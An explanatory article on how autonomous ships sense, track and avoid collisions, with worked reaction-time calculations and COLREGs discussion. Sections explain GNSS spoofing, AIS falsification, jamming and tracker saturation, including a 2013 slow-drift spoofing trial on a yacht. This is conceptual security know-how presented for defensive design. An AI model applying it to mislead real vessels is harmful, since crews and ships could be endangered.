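# Autonomous ship navigation under hostile inputs and short reaction times

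## How an autonomous vessel senses, decides and steers

An autonomous vessel is a ship or boat with an autonomous navigation system, which can navigate for at least part of a voyage, under specified conditions, without human intervention. The system takes measurements from satellite receivers, radar, cameras and other sensors, estimates where the vessel is and what surrounds it, picks a course and speed, and commands the rudder and engines. Even when every component works, the system can fail because someone feeds the sensors false information or because a danger develops faster than the vessel can detect it, choose a response and turn. These two problems make each other worse because checking whether a measurement is genuine takes time, and a fast vessel close to an obstacle has very little.

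Most crewless vessels at work in late 2026 are small. MarineLink's *Autonomy Offshore* describes uncrewed surface vessels (USVs, here usually small and often fast craft) already surveying seabeds, inspecting cables and monitoring wind farms, but treats the crewless ocean-going cargo ship as a longer-term prospect. The 24-metre Reach Remote 1 sails with nobody aboard, while the electric vessel Marit still carries two people pending approval (Krogness, *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*). Naval use is growing quickly. The US Navy went from four small USVs to hundreds during 2025 (Fletcher, *US Navy to deploy unmanned systems with surface forces this year*, 2026) and now plans to buy 30 medium ones (Naval Today, *US Navy plans 30 new medium unmanned surface vessels*, 2026). At the end of October, Seck reported a first deployment (*US Navy wants more visible role for drone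 boats as one deploys*, 2026). Merchant shipping is more cautious. Kei, a vice president of the classification society ABS, sees the focus moving from fully unmanned ships to supervised and remotely supported ones (*MASS Momentum*, 2026). Morgan expects crewed ships to dominate for the foreseeable future, even with a voluntary international safety code for autonomous cargo ships in effect since July (*IMO Adopts MASS Code*, 2026).

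### What the sensors measure

An invented encounter with round numbers illustrates the process. A USV is heading north at 10 metres per second (about 19 knots) in clear weather. A ship 2,000 metres to its east and 2,200 metres to its north is heading west at the same speed. The USV can learn the ship's position and motion in several ways, which differ in what they measure and whose information they rely on.

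| Source | What it provides | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| GNSS (satellite positioning, of which GPS is one system) | The vessel's own position, speed and time, from at least four satellites | A receiver aboard, which relies on signals from outside |
| Inertial sensors | The vessel's own acceleration and rate of turn | Instruments aboard, with no outside signal |
| AIS (the radio system by which ships broadcast their details) | Another ship's identity, position, course and speed | The other ship; the receiver takes it on trust |
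| Radar | Range and bearing of whatever reflects a radio pulse | The vessel's own measurement |
| Camera | Direction and appearance of an object; range only by inference | The vessel's own measurement, usually with a learned model to label the object |
| Lidar | Range and shape, from the return time of laser pulses | The vessel's own measurement |

Unlike the other sensors, AIS only relays what another ship reports about itself, and the receiving vessel measures none of it. *Navigating the Uncharted Waters* (2025) lists this dependence on other vessels' accuracy among the system's limits, along with spoofing, which means supplying a false signal that the receiver accepts as genuine. A missing AIS signal is also weak evidence that no vessel is there. *Cyber security risk assessment of navigation sensors in maritime autonomous surface ships* (Haatainen, 2026) states that the carriage requirement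 starts at 300 gross tons on international voyages and 500 on others, so many small craft need not transmit.

Honest senders also get their data wrong. In February 2026 the 27 EU states, the European Commission and six industry bodies asked the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, to revise its AIS guidelines to make the data more reliable (IMO, *Revision of the Revised guidelines for the onboard operational use*, 2026). IMO's *Revision of the Guidelines for the onboard operational use* (2026), another version of the text, names destination, arrival time and draught as the fields at issue. Collision calculations instead use position, course and speed, and the proposal would not make those more reliable for the receiving vessel.

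Designers still use AIS for good reasons. According to Haatainen, it has a range of about 20 nautical miles, is resilient to weather, and gives far more detail about a ship than a radar echo can.

A vessel's own measurements can be false. A radar receiver registers a fake pulse if it resembles the radar's own echo, and a GNSS receiver computes a position from any signals that pass for satellite signals. Inertial sensors are much harder to interfere with because they need no outside signal, but their small errors accumulate, so a position based on them alone drifts.

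### From contact to collision assessment

The USV's radar picks up an echo just under 3 kilometres away, about 42 degrees off the starboard bow. So far the echo is only a contact, meaning anything a sensor reports as a possible vessel or obstacle, and it could be a wave.

A single echo gives a contact's position but not its course or speed. The system works those out by following the contact over several measurements to build a track. It predicts where the contact should appear next, compares the prediction with the new measurement, and moves its estimate part of the way toward the measurement. If other sensors detect something in the same place, the system combines all the reports into one estimate of the surroundings, a step called sensor fusion.

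Accurate radar tracking takes time because each position measurement contains some error. Suppose each position is off by about 20 metres at random. A velocity computed from two positions 3 seconds apart is then off by roughly $20\sqrt{2}/3 \approx 9$ metres per second, which is almost the ship's entire speed. If the positions are 30 seconds apart, the error falls below 1 metre per second. An AIS message supplies course and speed immediately, so it is most tempting to rely on AIS when there is little time to react.

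With a track in hand the system can ask how close the two vessels will come. The closest point of approach is the smallest distance they will reach if neither changes course or speed. Let $r$ be the position of the ship relative to the USV and $v$ its velocity relative to the USV. The time to the closest point, and the distance at that time, are

$$t = -\frac{r \cdot v}{|v|^2}, \qquad d = |r + v\,t|.$$

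Here $r = (2000, 2200)$ metres, east component first, and $v = (-10, -10)$ metres per second, so $t = 42{,}000 / 200 = 210$ seconds. The ship will then be 100 metres west and 100 metres north of the USV. This closest point of approach, about 141 metres away, is far too close for a ship of any size.

The result is sensitive to its inputs. If the ship's speed is entered as 12 metres per second instead of 10 and the other inputs stay the same, the calculated distance rises to about 410 metres, even though the ship's actual motion hasn't changed.

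Sailors have long tested for collision risk by watching the other vessel's compass bearing, which doesn't require knowing its range or speed. If the bearing barely changes as the vessel approaches, there is a risk of collision. In this encounter, it shifts only from 42 to 40 degrees over the first 100 seconds. A camera with a reliable heading reference can make the same check without AIS.

### What the rules require

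The COLREGs, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea, govern what the USV should do next. The US Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland* includes the American provision that applies them to public and private vessels, so a navy's drone boat has no general exemption. Later decisions about manoeuvres depend on four parts of the rules.

Rule 5 requires a proper lookout at all times by sight, hearing and all other available means. Hearing matters even on a vessel with no crew, where it is easy to forget, because ships in fog signal their presence by sound.

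Rule 6 requires a vessel to keep to a safe speed, so that it can take effective action and stop within a suitable distance. That speed depends on factors including visibility, traffic, and the vessel's stopping distance and turning ability. A vessel with radar must also allow for how sea state and weather affect the radar, and for small craft that it may not detect in time.

Under Rule 8, a vessel should take avoiding action in ample time and make it large enough for the other vessel to notice by eye or on radar. The rule also warns against a series of small alterations. This is difficult for control software, which will make a small correction every second unless constrained.

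When two power-driven vessels cross, the one with the other on its starboard side is the give-way vessel. It must take early and substantial action to keep clear and, if it can, avoid passing ahead. The other is the stand-on vessel, which under Rule 17 must at first hold its course and speed. It may act once the give-way vessel is plainly failing to keep clear, and must act once the give-way vessel can no longer prevent the collision alone. These roles apply only to vessels in sight of one another, which the rules define as visual observation. In fog, two vessels that detect each other only by radar must both take avoiding action.

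None of these rules specifies a distance or a time. "Ample time" and "safe distance" are matters of seamanship, so whoever writes the software has to choose numbers for them. Rule 7 requires a vessel to assume that a risk of collision exists if there is any doubt, but it also forbids assumptions based on scanty information. A convincing false contact can therefore oblige a real vessel to move.

### Manoeuvre, command and hull

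The ship is on the USV's starboard side, so the USV gives way. Its planner tests possible changes of course and speed against the ship's predicted track and chooses a 40-degree turn to starboard, which takes the USV behind the ship. If the USV could change course instantly, the closest point of approach would grow from 141 metres to about 1,150. At this range, waiting 30 seconds for a better track before making the same turn would still give about 1,000 metres.

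A controller then converts the new course into a rudder angle and an engine setting. Some systems change speed before they change direction. *Solgenia* (2025) describes one such system on a test vessel for autonomous water taxis on lakes. The vessel follows a planned path on a timetable, and the collision-avoidance software controls how fast the timetable's clock runs. The clock runs at its normal rate until a tracked obstacle comes within a set safety distance, then slows, and the vessel slows with it. If the clock stops, the target point stops moving and the controller holds the vessel there. The paper describes the method as suboptimal but says it needs little computation, which matters on a small onboard computer. The method suits a lake, but a heavy ship cannot stop as soon as its timetable does, and a boat that stops in the path of a crossing ship may increase the danger.

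The hull responds last, because the rudder first turns the bow while the ship keeps sliding along its old path for a while before its track over the water curves. GNSS and inertial sensors measure the result, the controller adjusts, and the loop repeats. A falsified position can therefore do damage here too, because the controller will steer to correct an error that doesn't exist.

### Faults, weather and adversaries

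Bad data reaches this loop in three ways, and a safety case that lumps them together will be wrong about at least one.

Ordinary faults, such as a dead receiver, a corroded connector or a software crash, happen at times unrelated to the traffic, and spare sensors deal with them well. If three sensors each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of misleading the vessel in a given hour, and their failures are independent, the chance that all three mislead it in the same hour is one in a billion.

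Bad weather already undermines that calculation because it can degrade several sensors at once. Fog degrades both cameras and lidar, and heavy rain with a rough sea can clutter the radar picture and soak the camera lens at the same time. But weather is not deliberate, and its effects usually show in the data. Engineers can measure how each sensor degrades in it, and the COLREGs prescribe a sensible response, which is to slow down.

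An adversary selects the error, the moment and the place. The exact probability that sensors A, B and C all mislead the vessel is

$$P(A)\,P(B \mid A)\,P(C \mid A, B),$$

and the one-in-a-billion figure comes from replacing the two conditional terms with the sensors' ordinary failure rates. Someone who has falsified one source has every reason to falsify the next so that it agrees. If they have the means, both conditional terms approach one, and what remains is the chance that a capable person decides to try. No record of equipment failures contains that number, and neither do years of trouble-free sailing in waters where nobody attacked.

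A ship normally takes the position it broadcasts on AIS from its own GNSS receiver. False satellite signals over an area can therefore corrupt both the USV's own position and the positions that surrounding ships report. A single attack can thus affect both GNSS and AIS, even though a diagram of the system would show them as separate sensors.

For a related reason, averaging does not remove a deliberate offset. Random errors partly cancel, so the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements, but a deliberate offset remains. An adversary can also choose the direction of the error. A random error in the crossing ship's speed will sometimes make the encounter look worse than it is, and the USV turns unnecessarily. An adversary who wants a collision picks an error that makes a distance of 141 metres appear comfortably larger, and keeps the error small enough to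 pass for noise.

Redundancy is still useful. Haatainen concludes that attacks on a single navigation technology are relatively easy and inexpensive, but that effectively disabling the navigation system takes simultaneous attacks on several. That seems right, and it is a better argument for varied sensors than the one-in-a-billion calculation, because each additional kind of sensor adds to what the attacker must do. However, it is a judgement based on the literature and one expert interview, not a measurement. An attacker also doesn't need to disable the whole system, since one wrong estimate in the minute before a close crossing could be enough.

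### A cargo ship and a fast boat

The weakest part of the loop depends on the vessel. The Hokuren Maru No. 2, a 173-metre Japanese cargo ship, carries truckloads of raw milk along a fog-prone route busy with fishing boats. *Japan Certifies Its First RoRo with Autonomous Navigation* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports that the ship completed the approvals for autonomous navigation in commercial service in February 2026, though this does not necessarily mean it sails without a crew. *Unmanned Vessels Proliferate in today's "Hybrid Navy Extravaganza"* (Marine Technology News, 2026) includes two smaller USVs, the 40-foot Mirage and the 52-metre Spectre, whose maker gives a top speed of 30 knots. The Spectre covers its own length in 3.4 seconds at that speed, while the cargo ship takes about 19 seconds to cover its own length at an assumed 18 knots.

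A large cargo ship can carry its radar and cameras high enough to detect other vessels from far off. It needs that warning because its mass carries it onward long after the rudder moves. A small, fast USV turns within a much shorter distance, but its sensors sit low and pitch with every wave, and nearby crests can hide a contact. Other vessels also have trouble noticing it. The COLREGs require a masthead light visible at 6 miles on the cargo ship but only 3 miles on a 40-foot boat. Much of the cargo ship's available time goes into the turn itself, while the USV spends a larger share on detecting, checking and deciding, which false data slows down.

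## Working out how much time the vessel has

Whether a vessel can avoid an obstacle depends on its time budget and its reaction time. The time budget runs from when the obstacle becomes detectable to the last moment a manoeuvre can still avoid it. The reaction time runs from when the obstacle becomes detectable to when the vessel begins to respond. If the reaction time is longer than the budget, the vessel will hit the obstacle unless the obstacle moves out of the way. A designer can estimate both times before the vessel goes to sea.

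### The formula

Let $R$ be the range at which the obstacle becomes detectable and $v_c$ the closing speed, the rate at which the gap between the two vessels shrinks. Let $D$ be the part of that gap that the manoeuvre needs, including whatever clearance should remain at the end. The time budget is then

$$T = \frac{R - D}{v_c}.$$

The reaction time is a sum of delays:

$$t_{react} = t_{measure} + t_{confirm} + t_{cycle} + t_{compute} + t_{actuate}.$$

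The sensor has to take its next measurement, and the tracker needs several more before it treats the contact as real. The new track then waits for the planner's next cycle to start. The planner computes a manoeuvre, and the rudder and engine take time to carry out the command. Multiplying the total by the closing speed gives the distance lost before the vessel responds, so the vessel is safe only if

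$$R \geq v_c\, t_{react} + D.$$

In *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs*, Mandaokar and Rinner (2026) derive an almost identical geometric condition for a small drone that uses radar to dodge thrown balls. Earlier analysis assumed that the drone starts to evade as soon as it detects something. Mandaokar and Rinner add the time between the first track and the decision to move. This had a median of 61 milliseconds, compared with about 14 for processing a radar frame, so it made up most of the delay before the command.

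The choice of $R$ matters as much as the delays. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023), which deals with aircraft, uses the greatest distance at which the system is guaranteed to detect an obstacle and assumes that one lies just beyond it. Using a typical or best-case detection range would overstate the time budget. At sea the guaranteed distance changes with the waves, the rain and the target, so a figure for $R$ is of little use without the conditions it applies to.

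A measurement that arrives just after the planner has started a cycle waits almost a full cycle for the next one. The average wait is half a cycle, which is fine for predicting typical performance. A safety limit should use the full cycle at every stage, because a vessel that meets enough traffic will eventually face close to the longest wait at every stage in the same encounter.

### How often the information refreshes

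The table below lists how long each source or process takes and how far two vessels close in that time at 28.3 metres per second, the closing speed in the encounter worked out later. The radar tracking times come from IMO's *Adoption of the Revised Performance Standards for Radar Equipment* (2004). The AIS intervals come from ITU's *Technical characteristics for VHF automatic identification system using time division multiple access* (2026), the current standard from the UN's telecommunications agency. Mandaokar and Rinner give the camera latencies, and *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (2026) gives the planner times. The radar sweep and lidar rates are assumed typical values.

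| Source or process | Time | Gap closed at 28.3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Radar, one sweep at 24 turns a minute (assumed) | 2.5 s | 71 m |
| Radar tracker, trend of a target's motion | up to 60 s | 1,700 m |
| Radar tracker, predicted motion | up to 180 s | 5,090 m |
| AIS Class A, 14–23 knots, steady course | 6 s | 170 m |
| AIS Class A, 14–23 knots, changing course | 2 s | 57 m |
| AIS Class B, 14–23 knots, steady course | 15 s | 424 m |
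| Camera, sensor latency only | 0.007–0.026 s | under 1 m |
| Lidar, one frame at ten a second (assumed) | 0.1 s | 3 m |
| Planner, computation only | 0.001–0.3 s | up to 8 m |

IMO requires only that the radar picture refresh at an "adequate" period with minimum latency. Its tracking times are more definite, and they suit a ship that detects other vessels from miles away. IMO expects an X-band radar (the shorter-wavelength of the two marine types) with an antenna 15 metres up to detect a 10-metre boat without a reflector at 3.4 nautical miles, if there is no clutter from waves or rain. That is about 6,300 metres, or 223 seconds at the closing speed in the table. A tracker that took the full three minutes would still leave 43 seconds.

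A USV that detects the same boat at a few hundred metres cannot use those allowances. The permitted accuracy would not help it much either, because the calculated closest point of approach may be off by one nautical mile after one minute of steady tracking, and by 0.3 nautical miles (about 560 metres) after three minutes, both at 95 percent probability. These are minimum requirements, and a good tracker at short range should do much better. But even if the radar is certified to the standard, a USV designer cannot assume that the track will be ready in time.

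AIS reports arrive least often from the small craft that are hardest to detect by other means. Ships that must carry AIS use Class A equipment, while Class B is a lighter version for other vessels. A Class B boat on a steady course at 20 knots normally reports every 15 seconds. One type of Class B set shortens this to 5 seconds in a turn, but lengthens the steady interval to 30 seconds when the radio channel is crowded. The other type does not report more often in a turn. If a boat transmits honestly, a USV can receive its reports from miles away, long before its radar detects the boat. The reporting interval therefore matters mostly in the last few hundred metres, where the boat may have turned since its last report.

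The computation takes little time. In *Towards A COLREGs Compliant Autonomous Surface Vessel in a Constrained Channel* (2022), getting from a radar scan to COLREGs-compliant waypoints took about 0.3 seconds on a laptop processor, though the vessel did not follow the waypoints live. The slowest planner compared in *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control* also took about 0.3 seconds. These figures exclude the wait for new data and for the planner's next cycle, which is usually longer than the computation.

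### A fast boat and a late detection

A USV travelling at 35 knots and a 20-knot boat approaching it head-on close at 18.0 + 10.3 = 28.3 metres per second. The USV's speed is realistic for a small craft. *The Branching-Course MPC Algorithm for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (Eriksen, Breivik and colleagues, 2019) used an 8.45-metre research vessel capable of 18 metres per second, which is 35 knots. This example assumes 10 seconds to detect the boat and confirm a radar track, 5 seconds for planning and 2 seconds for the steering to respond.

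The 10 seconds come from a common rule for starting a track. *Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management* (2026) uses the standard version, in which the system starts a track after three matching detections in four consecutive scans. If the boat becomes detectable just after the antenna sweeps past it, the first echo comes 2.5 seconds later. Three more sweeps, one of which may miss the boat, bring the total to 10 seconds. Most of the 5 seconds for planning is the wait for the next planning cycle, since the computation takes a fraction of a second.

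The boats close by about 480 metres in the 17 seconds between radar detection and the start of the USV's turn. If the radar first detects the other boat at 400 metres, they collide after about 14 seconds, 3 seconds before the USV would have begun to turn. If the computer planned instantly, the boats would close by about 8 metres less before the turn.

The 400 metres is an assumption, far below the 3.4 miles in the standard. A USV carries its antenna much lower than 15 metres. Rain and waves also reduce detection, and IMO requires manufacturers to state in the user manual by how much, for light and heavy rain and for two sea states. Detection also depends on the target. One test boat in *A Scalable Hybrid Track-Before-Detect Tracking System* (2025), a radar trial in a Norwegian fjord, was about 4.7 metres long, sat low in the water and had a non-metallic hull, all of which weaken a radar echo.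 A designer should measure $R$ from the USV's own mast, with a boat like that as the target, in the worst sea the USV is meant to operate in.

Weak echoes also lengthen confirmation. *How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023) treats every frame as an independent chance to detect an object, so a detector that succeeds half the time needs two frames on average per detection. The delay is greater under the three-in-four rule. If each sweep detects the boat with probability 0.8, the rule takes about four sweeps on average, or 10 seconds. At 0.5 it takes nearly nine sweeps, or 22 seconds, because many attempts fail and start over. The total reaction time is then 29 seconds, during which the boats get about 820 metres closer.

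Even that may be optimistic, because successive sweeps aren't independent at sea. A swell that hides the boat on one sweep may still hide it on the next. The probability of detecting a boat on each sweep is also low at the edge of detection range, where early warning would help most.

### Solving for a safe speed

The condition can also be turned around to give the highest speed at which the USV can still avoid the other boat:

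$$v_{own} \leq \frac{R - D}{t_{react}} - v_{other}.$$

With 100 metres kept for the manoeuvre, the highest safe closing speed is 300 / 17 = 17.6 metres per second. The other boat accounts for 10.3 of that, which leaves the USV 7.4 metres per second, or about 14 knots.

This calculation is one way to quantify the safe speed that the COLREGs require. *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (2021) quotes Rule 8(e), under which a vessel must slow down or stop if it needs more time to assess the situation. But a USV that slows down only when it is in doubt has already used some of its available time. In the encounter above, it would have to be travelling at 14 knots before it detected anything.

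To maintain 35 knots, the USV would have to detect the boat at about 580 metres instead of 400, or cut its reaction time from 17 seconds to 10.6. Each extra 100 metres of detection range allows about 11 more knots of closing speed.

Slowing down only helps up to a point, because the other boat keeps approaching. A boat doing 20 knots covers 175 metres in 17 seconds, so even a stationary USV needs at least 275 metres of warning, including the 100 metres for the manoeuvre. The calculation also requires the speed of a boat that the USV hasn't detected yet, and the only safe value is the speed of the fastest traffic likely in the area. If other boats there also do 35 knots, no USV speed satisfies the condition at a detection range of 400 metres. The USV then needs a better sensor, a quicker tracker or to operate somewhere with slower traffic.

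The fixed 100 metres is a simplification, since a manoeuvre takes time and uses up more of the gap at a higher closing speed. Mandaokar and Rinner calculate the time to move sideways by a distance $y$ at a constant sideways acceleration $a$ as $\sqrt{2y/a}$. If the USV needs 20 metres of clearance and manages 1 metre per second squared, the move takes 6.3 seconds, and the safe speed falls from 14 knots to just under 12. The formula is only roughly right for a boat steered by a rudder, which may turn less sharply at low speed. The makers should measure the manoeuvre at the speed the calculation recommends, and repeat the calculation if the measurement differs from the value they used.

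Neither version relies on the other boat to act. In a head-on encounter, the COLREGs require both vessels to turn to starboard, which would add clearance. But a design that depends on the other boat turning has no margin if that boat's crew fails to notice the USV.

### The same delay on a cargo ship

A 300-metre cargo ship and another vessel, each travelling at 15 knots, approach head-on at 15.4 metres per second. During the same 17-second delay, the gap between them shrinks by about 260 metres, which is less than the cargo ship's length.

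The manoeuvre costs far more. IMO's *Standards for ship manoeuvrability* set limits in ship lengths, which convert as follows for this ship.

| Test | Limit | For a 300 m ship |
|---|---|---|
| Distance forward before the heading has changed by 90°, rudder hard over | 4.5 lengths | 1,350 m |
| Sideways distance when the heading has changed by 180° | 5 lengths | 1,500 m |
| Distance travelled before the first 10° of turn, with 10° of rudder | 2.5 lengths | 750 m |
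| Distance to stop with engines full astern | 15 lengths (20 at most, for very large ships) | 4,500 m (6,000 m) |

A ship that uses the whole allowance for a 90-degree turn travels 1,350 metres forward, which takes at least 175 seconds. The other vessel covers at least as much distance in that time, so the gap closes by about 2,700 metres during the turn. The reaction time adds 260 metres, about 9 percent of the total. For the USV, it accounted for 480 of the 580 metres needed, or 83 percent. Halving the reaction time would cut the distance needed by about 40 percent for the USV and about 4 percent for the cargo ship.

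A ship can usually avoid another by turning less than 90 degrees. But with moderate rudder, even the first 10 degrees may take 750 metres, or more than a minute and a half.

Most cargo ships stop well within the limit. IMO's *Explanatory Notes to the Standards for Ship Manoeuvrability* (2002) give a simple formula for the stopping distance in ship lengths:

$$S = A \ln(1 + B) + C.$$

Here $A$ reflects the ship's mass relative to the resistance of its hull, $B$ compares that resistance at the starting speed with the astern thrust, and $C$ accounts for the distance covered while the engine reverses. With IMO's typical values, a 300-metre diesel cargo ship at 15 knots stops in about 3.3 to 6.4 lengths, or 1,000 to 1,900 metres. IMO's example, a steam-turbine tanker of the same length, takes 15.5 lengths, or 4,650 metres. The same model gives a stopping time of more than 20 minutes. Both results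 assume the engine needs 60 seconds to reach full astern thrust, more than three times the navigation system's entire delay.

Refresh cycles limit small, fast craft, while inertia limits large ships. The cargo ship usually has time for a slow and careful tracker. IMO expects a radar 15 metres up to detect a ship of more than 500 gross tons at 8 nautical miles in clear conditions, which leaves about 13 minutes before a 90-degree turn must begin, well over the three minutes needed for tracking. But the ship has to commit to a manoeuvre much earlier than the USV. If an obstacle first appears 1,000 metres ahead, a ship that needs 2,700 metres for its turn can't complete it in time, however fast its electronics are.

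These limits don't carry over to a USV. They apply mainly to ships at least 100 metres long, exclude high-speed craft, and describe a fully loaded ship in calm, deep water. IMO cautions that they don't directly show how a ship performs in other, often more realistic conditions, and that wind, waves and current affect small ships more. The value of $D$ for a USV has to come from trials of that hull, in waves as well as in flat water.

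### What changes between measurements

So far both vessels have held their course and speed until the USV responds. A real boat can turn at any moment, and the USV learns of it only from later measurements. If the boat accelerates sideways at $a$, it will be

$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2} a t^2$$

away from its predicted position after $t$ seconds. At 2 metres per second squared, that is about 6 metres after one radar sweep of 2.5 seconds and 100 metres after 10 seconds. (A 20-knot boat in a steady turn at that acceleration curves round, and ends about 90 metres from the prediction.) Because the error grows with the square of the time, four missed sweeps are about sixteen times as bad as one.

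The obvious remedy is to measure more often. Whether it works depends on what the tracker does with the extra measurements.

A planner that reacts to all the noise in radar positions performs poorly. In full-scale trials, Eriksen and colleagues found that noisy estimates of other vessels' course and speed made an earlier planner repeatedly change its intended manoeuvre, so they developed one that tolerates noise better. Another common response is to smooth the track by fitting the velocity to measurements from a longer period. IMO's radar standard requires both effective smoothing and the earliest possible detection of a target's manoeuvres, but smoothing over a longer period delays that detection.

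If a tracker fits a straight line through the last 10 seconds of positions, the velocity it reports is effectively the boat's velocity 5 seconds ago, at the middle of that period. If the boat is turning with an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the reported velocity will be wrong by about 10 metres per second. Using a hundred camera frames instead of five radar echoes over the same 10 seconds reduces the random error but not this lag.

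A designer can use the extra measurements to shorten the period instead. The random error of the fitted velocity is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma}{T_w^{3/2} f^{1/2}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the error of one position, $T_w$ the length of the period and $f$ the number of measurements per second. To keep the velocity as accurate as before, $T_w$ can shrink only with the cube root of the increase in $f$. Measuring eight times as often halves the lag. The real gain is smaller if the errors of successive measurements resemble each other, as they do when a camera films the same patch of glare for several seconds.

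Mandaokar and Rinner reached a similar result for drones. They calculate that, for an obstacle first detected at 2 metres, switching from a camera with a 26-millisecond delay to one with a 7-millisecond delay raises the allowable speed only from 3.38 to 3.49 metres per second. They conclude that the safe speed depends mainly on detection range, an accurate velocity estimate and the drone's agility. However, their radar had advantages over the marine radar in the example because it delivered 100 frames a second and measured velocity from the first track.

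Because the three-in-four rule is based on sweeps, doubling the antenna speed of a rotating marine radar halves the confirmation time, provided the radar still detects the boat equally well on each sweep. The lag from smoothing needs a different fix. The drone's tracker runs several motion models at once, so it can shift towards a turning model when the measurements no longer fit a straight line. For a buyer comparing two systems, the time between the start of a target's turn and a corrected track therefore matters more than the sensor's frame rate.

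### How an adversary shortens the budget

An adversary can sometimes cause a collision just by slowing the system down, without creating a convincing false ship. Each delay may look like the result of bad weather or a busy day.

Jamming, which masks a genuine signal with noise, can delay detection. In the 35-knot encounter, the USV's safe speed falls from 14 knots to under 9 if detection range drops from 400 to 350 metres. Interference that hides only some of the echoes leaves the boat visible but lengthens confirmation, as in the case where the average rose from 10 to 22 seconds. False or conflicting reports can also lengthen confirmation if the system responds to doubt by waiting for more evidence, since each such check adds time.

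Extra contacts can also use up the tracker's capacity. IMO requires ship radars to handle at least 20 to 40 acquired targets, depending on the size of the ship, and to warn when they are close to the limit. The track-starting scheme in *Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management* serves requests in order of arrival, and once every slot is in use, a new track must wait until an old one ends. A real boat that appears after many false contacts may therefore have to wait for a track, however strong its echo is. Some attacks on cameras similarly increase the work a learned detector does on each image.

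If confirmation takes 5 seconds longer, the safe speed falls to about 6.5 knots if the detection range stays at 400 metres, and to about 2 knots if the range also drops by 50 metres. A USV with a fixed speed limit of 14 knots would continue at an unsafe speed, so the system should keep measuring its detection range and confirmation time under way and lower the limit when either gets worse. Lowering the limit protects against collision, but it also lets an adversary who can slightly degrade the sensors bring the USV almost to a halt.

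## Checking the vessel's own position

A USV needs to know its own position on the chart to avoid shoals, because radar can't detect rock below the surface and a downward-looking echo sounder detects it too late. It can avoid other vessels without knowing its own position, because radar directly measures where they are relative to it. Nearly all vessels get their chart position from GNSS, whose signals an adversary can block or imitate.

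### Why a receiver accepts false signals

GNSS signals are faint by the time they reach the sea, so noise on the same frequencies easily drowns them out. A jammed receiver usually stops reporting a position.

Spoofing exploits the openness of civil GNSS, the part of the service available to everyone. In *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, Bhatti and Humphreys explain that civil signals are unencrypted and unauthenticated, have a publicly documented format, and carry highly predictable data. An ordinary receiver can't tell a good imitation from the real signal, and it computes its position from the imitation if the imitation is stronger. A spare receiver doesn't help, because the same false signals reach both.

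### Why a slow drift is worse than a lost signal

In June 1995 an antenna cable came loose on the cruise ship Royal Majesty shortly after it left Bermuda for Boston. The GPS unit switched to estimating the position from compass and speed, and nobody on the bridge noticed. The ship ended up 31 kilometres off its track and ran aground near Nantucket. Bhatti and Humphreys recount that integrated bridge systems indicated a loss of GNSS more clearly after the accident. An autonomous vessel can use the same warning to switch to other sensors, or to enter a fallback state if those are not good enough.

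A false position triggers no such warning, and the autopilot acts on it. Suppose the vessel's true sideways distance from its planned track is $e$, and the false signal adds an offset $b$. The autopilot receives $e + b$ and steers until that sum is zero, so the vessel settles at

$$e = -b.$$

If the reported position is offset to one side, the autopilot steers the vessel the same distance to the other side of its planned track, while the chart display shows it on the track. A more precise autopilot does not correct this error, because it only keeps the false position closer to the track.

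Software can easily reject a false jump of several kilometres in the reported position because it implies an impossible speed, but a slow false drift prompts only a slight change of heading. In a simulation by Bhatti and Humphreys, the ship strayed more than a kilometre from its track with a shift in average heading small enough for a crew to attribute to wind or current.

A position offset along the track causes no steering correction, so the vessel stays on its line but makes its next planned turn too early or too late. In a narrow channel, this can be just as dangerous as an offset across the track.

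### How the false position spreads

A false GNSS position reaches both the chart display and the vessel's AIS broadcasts. A satellite compass, which works out heading from GNSS signals, can also give false readings. Magnetic and gyroscopic compasses use GNSS only for small corrections. Bhatti and Humphreys estimate that, outside the polar regions, even a position error of tens of kilometres changes their readings by only about a degree.

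A closest point of approach calculated from AIS depends on the GNSS positions of both the other ship and the vessel itself. If their offsets are $b_{other}$ and $b_{own}$, the error in relative position is $b_{other} - b_{own}$. Equal offsets therefore cancel out, but an offset affecting only one vessel remains as an error. In the crossing encounter worked out earlier, the true closest distance was 141 metres. If the USV's own position were 300 metres off in the worst direction, the distance calculated from AIS would be about 440 metres.

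False signals covering a whole area can make many ships report the same wrong position. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, analysed AIS reports from more than 367,000 vessels and found ships near Gaza whose reported positions all converged on an airport in Jordan. The distance calculated between any two of those positions would be close to zero.

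Radar still measures the range and bearing of other vessels correctly when the USV's own position is wrong. But the navigation system adds that position to each radar track to convert it to chart coordinates, so the error shifts the whole traffic picture against the chart. A boat close to shore may then appear to be on land, and a tracker that ignores echoes from charted land would discard it. A ship may also appear twice, once from radar and once from AIS. A designer can avoid much of this by calculating collision risk from relative measurements and using GNSS only to place the USV on the chart.

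### The 2013 yacht experiment

In June 2013, Bhatti and Humphreys tested a slow-drift spoofing attack on the White Rose of Drachs, a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, by invitation. According to their university, UT Austin, the team wanted to measure how difficult spoofing was at sea and how easily the bridge sensors could reveal it.

The team supplied a false position that drifted sideways from the yacht's planned track. The crew kept the reported position within 200 metres of the track with ordinary course corrections, which took the yacht itself off the track. At first the drift was slow enough to pass for an ocean current. When the yacht was 200 metres off its track, the team made the drift about four times as fast. They stopped the drift at 700 metres, which left the yacht sailing parallel to its planned track.

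People were steering, but an autopilot following the same reported position would have made the same corrections. The experiment showed that a real ship would respond to a false drift. It was a single trial with the spoofing equipment on board, so it is weak evidence about how easily an outsider could do this from a distance.

### Comparing GNSS with a prediction

The basic defence is to predict where the vessel should be without GNSS and compare the two positions. Starting from a trusted position $p_0$, the prediction is

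$$\hat{p}(t) = p_0 + \int_0^t (u + \hat{c})\,d\tau,$$

where $u$ is the velocity through the water, from the speed log and compass, and $\hat{c}$ is the estimated current. The system raises an alarm when the GNSS position differs from $\hat{p}$ by more than a threshold.

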